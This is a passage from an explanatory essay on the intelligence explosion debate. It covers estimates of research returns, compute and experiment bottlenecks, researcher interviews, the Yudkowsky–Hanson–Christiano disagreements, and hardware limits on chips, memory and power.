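The value of r determines whether an acceleration sustains itself but has little effect on the size of the initial jump, so an r below 1 still allows a large burst of progress at first. Suppose r is 0.7, and replacing human researchers with a much larger AI workforce immediately makes research ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first eight still take less than three years, instead of eight at the old pace.

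### Why the formula cannot hold forever

In the formula, A reaches infinity after 58 months when r is 1.5. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. People who use such models think the formula could describe a long stretch of progress before something stops it.

One obstacle is the time each trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. He illustrates it with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. This extreme case assumes that improvements never get harder to find, and it requires engineers to design, manufacture and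 install a new generation of chips in a month, then a day, then a second.

Each new generation of software also takes time to produce. Chan and colleagues estimate that a large training run can take three months or more. In the example where r is 1.5, the seventh doubling takes exactly three months, and every later one takes less. To keep to that schedule after the seventh doubling, developers would have to improve models without retraining them, shorten the training runs, or get more than one doubling out of each run.

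Ord proves that A cannot reach infinity in a finite time if the generation time has any lower limit, however small. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each trip around the loop can bring a larger improvement than the last. He therefore expects this to be the normal result of a very strong feedback loop. His proof rules out the most extreme version of the explosion, but years of progress could still fit into months.

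The other obstacle is the limit on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume that between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of improvement remain. Even the low figure is a millionfold, or about 20 doublings. In the example, the formula would reach the twentieth doubling less than three weeks before the date at which it breaks down, so the generation time would probably slow progress long before the efficiency limit did.

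Davidson and Houlden combined these limits with a range of values for r and for the initial jump in speed. They estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that a software explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. These probabilities depend heavily on Davidson and Houlden's own guesses about the inputs, but the forecast is far more modest than the vertical curve that critics often attack.

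Ord also questions what A measures. A model in which the same chips run more and more copies of an AI researcher describes an explosion in the amount of labor, but doesn't show the researchers becoming more intelligent. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence, but nobody has a good formula for how intelligence translates into research output.

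### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If software efficiency grows by 20 percent a year while research effort grows by 10 percent, r is about 2. This works only if both have grown steadily for a long time.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how far wrong a simple ratio of growth rates can be. The paper studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and measured research effort by the number of tests its contributors ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second suggests an r of 2.4, well above the threshold for an explosion. A statistical model fitted to the same data gave an r of 0.83, which is below the threshold. That model allowed for uneven progress, including a sudden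 improvement in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

For AI itself, the most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and compared efficiency gains with the number of papers published in three subfields. They made a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar method for the leading labs in general.

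| Technology | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 (Erdil and colleagues) | Number of researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming that research has some effect |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the subfield | 90% intervals run from as low as 0.4 to as high as 3.2 |
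| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | OpenAI's staff and computing, 2022–2025 | About 1 | Not estimated |
| Algorithms for training AI (Cunningham and colleagues) | Staff and computing at frontier labs | About 1 | "Very rough" |

The whole 90 percent interval lies above 1 only for language models, and only when papers are used to measure research effort. That measure leaves out ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill note that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research, which the company also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

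Other problems bias the estimates of r upward. Computing power grew very quickly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements help much more at large scale. An estimate that credits researchers with all of these gains will overstate r for a period when the supply of chips barely grows.

The estimates also depend on how much computing power research requires. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies but the supply of chips for their experiments does not. Ho and Whitfill calculate that computing makes up about two-thirds of a lab's research costs. Under a standard assumption about how labor and computing combine, this reduces the effective value of r to a third of the original, so even 1.9 becomes about 0.6 and all their estimates fall below the threshold. Machine-learning engineers have pressed this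 objection hardest, and the evidence on it is mixed.

I would be a mistake to average the numbers in the table and conclude that r is about 1.

 They measure different technologies with different inputs, and none of them comes from a period in which AI did most of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The loop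 is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips, but it has been getting stronger.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull ahead

In these formulas, A could be the software of a single company or of the whole industry. When Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, the main issue was whether the feedback loop would run within one company or across the industry.

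Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself from a modest level to far beyond everyone else within weeks or even hours. He thought that intelligence depended on a few deep insights about design, and that a small project could find them first. He argued that humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, yet only humans build rockets, so a fairly small change in design can make an enormous difference. On this view, outsiders might see little warning, because AI would have a limited effect on the economy until one project crossed the threshold for rapid self-improvement.

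Hanson also expected fast change. He thought the world economy might one day double in weeks or months, after a speed-up like those that came with farming and industry. But he expected the gains to be spread widely. In his view, capable AI would need many modest tools and a large store of knowledge, which no single team could produce. Developers would trade and copy one another's improvements, so the leaders would stay fairly close together, and AI would visibly transform the economy as it improved.

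The example with r at 1.5 shows why copying matters. Suppose two companies follow the same curve six months apart and share nothing. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as good as its rival's. After four years the leader is still six months ahead, but its software is four times as good. Ord gives this widening gap in quality as one reason an intelligence explosion could produce a winner-take-all contest. Hanson would answer that employees change jobs, papers circulate and rivals imitate products, so the second company doesn't have to rediscover everything. That answer applies less to a lab that keeps its best models and methods secret.

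### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano accepted that AI would accelerate AI research, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what the world would look like just before that happened. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Companies would immediately put that weaker system to work because it would already be worth a lot of money. By the time the stronger system arrived, progress would already be fast, and it would be a smaller step.

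Under Amdahl's law, research accelerates gradually if automation spreads evenly. Automating half of the work in a project makes it twice as fast, and automating 80 percent makes it five times as fast. A lab that passes through each of these stages will accelerate for some time before it automates everything, but a lab whose next model raises the automated share from 10 percent to 95 percent will go from almost no speedup to a twentyfold one.

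Yudkowsky thought jumps like the second were quite possible. When he and Christiano discussed this in 2021, he again cited the difference between humans and chimpanzees as an example of abilities that bring little benefit until enough of them are combined. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI companies spend heavily on making their systems useful and would not leave such large gains unexploited for long.

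They also expected different warning signs. Christiano expected benchmarks to improve steadily, investment and revenue to grow rapidly, and the economy to be growing unusually fast before the most powerful systems appeared. Yudkowsky expected more sudden departures from trend. He thought the economy might look fairly normal until very late, because regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI systems from having much effect on output. They struggled to find near-term events they disagreed about, but they did settle on a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

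Unlike Hanson, both men could accept the same value of r. They disagreed about how AI systems gain the abilities that make the formula apply. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possibility between the two positions, in which AI becomes good at improving some parts of model training well before others. Progress would then speed up when AI masters one part and slow when another holds it back.

### What Chan and colleagues conclude about frictions

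The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues combines the theorists' argument with the views of academics and senior lab scientists. They estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens during a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives 20 million automated researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

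The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic. It also does not show how much 20 million researchers would achieve without more chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers probably matter a lot, because progress would slow dramatically if the labs had a tenth as many. The AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 were less sure, since they rated research effort as less important to past progress than cheaper computing.

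To model diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, which give an r of about 1.4. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, they calculate that each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now. The calculation assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck.

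The calculation also depends on a less noticed parameter, how much adding researchers speeds up progress. In Ho and Whitfill's data, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

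Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and they are also cautious about data. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. AI can generate its own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and much of AI research. This is harder in biology, where researchers may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. An explosion could therefore produce AI that is far better at improving algorithms but not equally good at everything else.

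Tasks that are hard to automate could also hold progress back, as Amdahl's law implies. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others showing that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as long training runs would limit the pace. Developers can improve a model after its initial training, and more efficient methods can shorten the next run, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

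Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion is consistent with the evidence, but that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to start one. They want governments to consider requiring frontier labs to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same figures because, without them, outsiders can only estimate r from proxies such as staff numbers and published papers.

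## The machine-learning engineers' case: slow experiments and missing ideas

The theorists' simplest model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Many machine-learning engineers doubt this because, in their own work, testing an idea usually means training a model, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the training run to finish. Others doubt that AI can supply the important ideas. Practitioners disagree on both points, and some of the strongest replies to these doubts come from researchers at frontier labs.

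### One turn of the research cycle

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes the work in detail, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. The interviewees' predictions are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, but their description of the research cycle is still useful.

| Step | What it involves | What faster thinking would do | Ease of automation, as judged in 2024 |
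|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Choosing a question and planning experiments | Shorten a step that is already brief | Research direction hard, detailed plans unclear |
| Code | Writing a prototype, making it efficient, debugging | Save the most working time | Prototypes and debugging easier, efficiency work unclear |
| Training run | Allocating chips, starting the run, watching for faults | Save setup time and failed runs, but leave the computation as long as before | Monitoring easier, organizing large runs unclear |
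| Analysis | Interpreting the results and finding their causes | Shorten it | Hard |

Researchers move back and forth between these steps. A strange result can start a smaller cycle inside the larger one, with its own hypotheses and experiments.

Suppose one cycle takes ten days, eight for thinking, coding and analysis and two for the training run. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person finishes the eight days' work in 0.8 days, but the run still takes two, so the cycle takes 2.8 days. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

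1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the overall speedup is about 3.6. By Amdahl's law, it can't exceed 5 however large s becomes, because the two-day training run remains. If the training run took five of the ten days, the limit would be 2.

The value of p varies a lot between researchers. Owen's participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those who worked on large models described it as a significant challenge. Two engineers could therefore describe their own work accurately and still reach very different conclusions about how much AI would speed it up.

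The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. With far more time to think, they might plan carefully enough to need three runs instead of ten, or learn as much from a smaller model. Most of the theorists' replies depend on such changes.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists describe the trade-off between people and machines with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. If labor (L) and computing power for experiments (K) are equally important at the start, a common version is

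R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L). If K and L both start at 1, R also starts at 1. Adding labor shrinks 1/L toward zero, but 1/K stays at 1, so even unlimited labor can at most double output.

The table shows how output would grow from 1 if a lab added researchers but no chips.

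| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The supply of chips eventually caps research output if the elasticity is below 1, but only slows its growth if the elasticity is 1 or higher.

This weakens Chan and colleagues' argument that extra researchers must matter a lot because losing most of them would be so damaging. Losing researchers can be disastrous even when adding them achieves little. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labor to a tenth reduces output by 82 percent, while multiplying it by ten raises output by only 82 percent.

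For years, nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that other industries should be the guide in the meantime. In US manufacturing, the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7, which Epoch AI considered low enough for a software explosion to fizzle out. But a factory worker without a machine may be unable to make anything, while a researcher short of chips can still look for a cleverer experiment.

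In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, computing and labor probably substitute well for each other.

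Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, high enough to make a software explosion plausible. When they replaced a company's total computing power with the number of experiments it could run near the size of the newest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

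The two estimates conflict because the price of a calculation fell while the price of an experiment at the scale of the newest models rose, even relative to wages. Those models grew faster than calculations became cheaper. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on computing, perhaps because it was a cheap replacement for labor, or perhaps because they had no replacement for increasingly expensive experiments.

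The data cannot show which explanation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

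Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the program would be about five times faster with ten times the computing power. By that guess, each 1 percent increase in computing power adds about 0.7 percent to the pace. The guess fits the view that chips are scarce, but it doesn't show what ten times as many researchers would achieve.

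### Getting more from each experiment

Theorists reply that better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. This is true if the experiments stay the same size. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the newest models more powerful for a given amount of computing, so a lab can't run any more experiments near the level of those models than before. The reply therefore works only if researchers can learn enough from smaller experiments. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, identifies whether they can as a central point of disagreement about a software explosion.

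The evidence on small experiments is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that improvements to the initial stage of training raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A lab that tested only small models might have missed much of the benefit. But companies were building ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked at that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and may get better at it with further research.

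Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports a wide range of answers from lab researchers. In March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each worker, which would multiply the labor by 900. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

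| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Progress at the normal pace, and time needed in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in under 4 months; 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years |
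| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Forethought summarized the overall range as 2 to 20 times the normal pace, far less than the 900-fold increase in labor. In the production function with equal weights, a twofold gain from 900 times the labor corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, and a twentyfold gain to about 0.93. Because both are below 1, output has a ceiling. At 0.5 the ceiling is twice the starting level, but at 0.93 it is about 10,000 times that level, too high to matter much in practice.

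These are rough guesses from five people the interviewers knew through professional networks. The five probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. Still, the guesses show that researchers who agree that computing power is the bottleneck can differ tenfold on how much it matters.

The interviewers also asked about ways around the bottleneck. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5 percent to fivefold. Large runs would benefit least, because engineers already remove most bugs at a smaller scale. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to tenfold, but one researcher warned that some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for instance, improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

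They also disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could be improved. One thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could, given how noisy the results are. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value. If so, an AI that could pick them out would save a lot of computing.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill directly. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. The model or person chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of computing per attempt. The test compared how much computing each needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models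 has doubled about every three months.

This is the strongest evidence for the theorists' reply, because choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding chips. In the example where unlimited labor at most doubles output, getting twice as much from every hour of computing raises the limit from 2 to 4 times the original output.

But the test is much easier than frontier research in some respects. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, and none of the experiments needed more than one chip. Success on the test doesn't show that a model can predict what will work in a training run thousands of times larger. The models' final scores relative to the experts improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Their ability to reach a good result with few resources was improving faster than their ability to find an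 outstanding one.

### Missing ideas and missing data

Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, and data came up in 5. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. Both optimists and skeptics made this distinction, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants, however, thought that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the harder problem is telling which are good.

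*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 participants with a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Participants who doubted that AI would soon improve itself most often said that it might first need a breakthrough, perhaps in memory, creativity or research taste. A computer can check whether a program works, but not whether an idea will transform a field ten years later.

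How much a missing ability limits progress depends on how well other research tasks can compensate for it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose AI could do unlimited amounts of 80 percent of the work, and the human researchers all moved to the other 20 percent. If the tasks could not substitute for each other at all, research output could rise at most fivefold, as under Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution, 0.61, the maximum would be about 62-fold, and at the top of his range, 0.83, it would be about 13,000-fold.

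That elasticity is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and such models draw on estimates of how capital and labor substitute for each other outside AI research. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

He does estimate how quickly the human-only share is shrinking, using the time horizons of AI models. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, which was fast enough to support an explosion in 85 percent of his simulations. But he measures a task's difficulty by its length. Someone who thinks that coming up with a new idea is a different kind of work from a long programming job will reject that measure, and therefore the estimate.

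Measurements of AI models' research judgment have started to count against the strongest version of the skeptics' view. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which the company's model Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. Choosing a good next step is still far short of inventing a new approach to AI, but the skeptics count both as "taste."

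Data may be a separate limit. A frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that data could determine how far self-improvement would go. One researcher in the Forethought interviews suggested that a lab could produce more data by organizing many AI workers to do better work together than any one model could, then train the next model to imitate the results. Another interviewee pointed out that robotics depends on data from the physical world, which arrives slowly however many AI workers a lab has. That researcher proposed using the AI workers' extra thinking to design laboratories that give faster feedback.

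### When human time drops out

Many frontier-lab researchers see no such barrier. One told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The argument has a solid basis, since all eight of Owen's participants said that engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. Once AI does this work, a researcher can test many more ideas. Good ideas may seem scarce partly because researchers lack the time to try them.

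The same lab researcher said AI must first be able to evaluate and rank its own answers. Until then, a person must check each result before the next experiment can start. After that, the system can keep going by itself, and human time, which he called a "massive binding constraint", will "drop out". A professor in the same study similarly expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to do all they could to remove them.

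Cost is also part of the case. Three of Owen's participants suggested that labs might not want to run AI researchers even if they worked, because the chips would be more useful for experiments. By contrast, a former frontier-lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

OpenAI has chosen to use more of its scarce chips to run AI workers, which suggests that it values their labor highly. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share of research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, so this growth doesn't show how much less computing was left for experiments.

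If all the human time were removed from the ten-day example, the two days of machine time would remain, and research would be five times as fast. This would be an enormous change for a lab, but fitting ten years of progress into one would also require shorter runs or learning more from each run. The lab researchers have good reason to expect the fivefold speedup, because they can see how much of their own work is coding and waiting for colleagues. Their experience is less informative about the further speedup, since no lab has yet run out of human delays to remove.

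Even confident forecasts from the labs allow for this. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a smaller model. Frontier models might be harder because they cost far more and depend on many people's work. He was more tentative about creativity, where his expectation depended on whether scaling trends continued.

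### Public arguments against a jump

François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning software Keras, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, tools and a surrounding culture, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more. He noted that science already improves its own methods, yet advances at a roughly steady pace despite fast-growing resources, because each field runs into bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Field and colleagues cite him as a leading critic for this reason.

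The theorists reply that their model already includes diminishing returns, through the returns to research (r), and that science has never had a workforce that grows with its own discoveries. Chollet wrote before language models could do useful programming, so his essay is better evidence about feedback loops in general than about current AI. He has since co-founded a company that is trying to build general AI, which is compatible with his original position because he objected to a runaway process, not to the possibility of machines as capable as people.

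Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, do not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, and that making them larger will not solve the problem. He expects human-level AI to need new designs and to arrive gradually. He still held this view in late 2025, when he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on such designs.

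Even if LeCun is right about language models, an explosion could still happen. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI that was good only at narrow, easily checked research might discover the missing method, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. This depends on the earlier question of whether a search through many checkable improvements can lead to a fundamentally new idea.

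Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Cotra summarizes it in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, written with Narayanan, as the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can fix the failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. In a later article with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual gains.

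This argument is strong for products that deal with the public, but it applies less to AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure the effect entirely on a computer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the "narrow" capability that helps AI improve algorithms from the "broad" capability that makes it useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capability can accelerate while broad capability does not.

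## The hardware engineers' case: chips, power and factories

An AI system needs chips that someone has to design, manufacture and power, however good its software becomes. Some people who work on hardware, or on software closely tied to it, think these physical requirements rule out a sudden jump in AI capability. Tim Dettmers made the fullest recent case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let large models run on cheap hardware. Dan Fu answered him the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and heads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip.

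Neither man is a chip designer, though both know the constraints on chips in detail. Their essays and the remarks of a few well-known executives are individual opinions that can't be treated as representative of hardware engineers, because there is no survey of the profession to compare them with.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. To produce each token, a chip must move parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits and multiply them by other numbers. Sending a signal along a wire means charging the wire, so a longer wire takes more energy and time. According to figures the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz presented in 2014, multiplying two 32-bit numbers used about 4 picojoules, while fetching one 32-bit number from memory outside the chip used about 640 picojoules.

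Designers therefore put some memory right beside the arithmetic circuits, but only a little fits there. Larger memories are slower. In a guide to GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), Dettmers compares them to bigger warehouses, where you have to walk further to fetch an item even if you know where it is. By his figures, a GPU's largest on-chip memory is 3 to 5 times as fast as its main memory, and the registers next to the arithmetic units are about 200 times as fast.

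A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip from 2024, can read about 8 terabytes a second from its main memory, so reading the model once takes 12.5 milliseconds. Generating one token requires about two calculations per parameter, or 200 billion. The B200 can do about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, so the arithmetic takes only 0.04 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory.

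Companies avoid most of this waste by serving hundreds of users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to everyone's request. This makes tokens cheaper but doesn't speed up any single answer. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the delay can't be shorter than the time needed to read all the parameters. For automated AI research, memory bandwidth therefore limits how fast each artificial researcher can think, while the amount of arithmetic the chips can do limits how many can work at once. A lab can raise the speed by splitting the model across many chips, but then the chips spend time communicating.

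Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers chips from 2010 to 2023, found that computing performance doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only about every four. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* reports that bandwidth improves two to three times per chip generation, while the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

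Using fewer bits per number helps with both problems. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that a chip has to move and roughly doubles the arithmetic it can do. But engineers have already gone from 16 bits to 4 for some work, and no number can have less than one bit, so they can gain at most another factor of four this way. Dettmers's own experiments suggested that the accuracy lost by going much below 4 bits outweighs the memory saved.

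### Why Dettmers expects hardware to stall

Dettmers argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers could add only once. He cites 16-bit numbers, circuits specialized for multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks the remaining gains will come from better design of whole racks of chips, and he expects those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

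Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave figures in 2023 that support part of this. He attributed a thousandfold gain in a decade to simpler number formats (16-fold), more complex instructions (12.5-fold), better manufacturing (2.5-fold) and skipping zeros in the calculations (2-fold). Manufacturing, which is what people usually mean by Moore's law, contributed less than everything except skipping zeros, and the 16-fold gain from number formats can't be repeated.

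Dettmers then argues that linear progress requires exponentially growing resources. For years, he says, AI developers hardly noticed this because exponential improvement in GPUs roughly offset the growing demand. Once chips stop improving, each further step in capability takes several times the resources of the last. He expected scaling to become physically infeasible after one or perhaps two more years.

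He thinks superintelligent AI would face these limits too. In his view, it could not speed up the development, testing and manufacture of memory chips, and it would find little to improve in the transformer design, which he considers close to physically optimal. He expects it would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier.

Part of Dettmers's conclusion depends on his definition of AGI, which includes the ability to do physical work. He expects robots to have limited economic value outside factories that are already automated. A theorist could accept all of that and still expect an explosion in AI research, because that research doesn't require robots. Dettmers does see AI as a useful tool. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90 percent of all code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95 percent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*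 from his dictation.

### Factories and power

Better chips and more chips both take years to arrive. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Such a factory depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Three companies make nearly all the stacked memory that AI chips need. Even when the factory and the chip design are ready, a wafer typically spends three months or more in production.

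In 2026, Chip Briefing's *Weekly* summarized *The Economist*'s list of bottlenecks, which included shortages of GPUs, memory chips and ordinary processors, too little investment along the supply chain, and public opposition to data centers. The newsletter also relayed a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that DeepSeek lacked the computing power to deploy its latest model at scale. DeepSeek is known for efficient software, so its case shows that a company with good algorithms still needs chips to serve many users.

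Electricity is more disputed as a bottleneck. A large data center can need as much power as a city, and buyers of big gas turbines have faced waits of several years. But Ho and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so AI companies can afford expensive power if it is available quickly.

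These delays are a strong objection to an explosion that depends on new hardware. Ord's generation time for chips is measured in years. An AI that designed a much better chip tomorrow would still have to wait for engineers to test it, a factory to make it and a data center to install it. Faster thinking would shorten the design work, but not the chemical processing or the construction.

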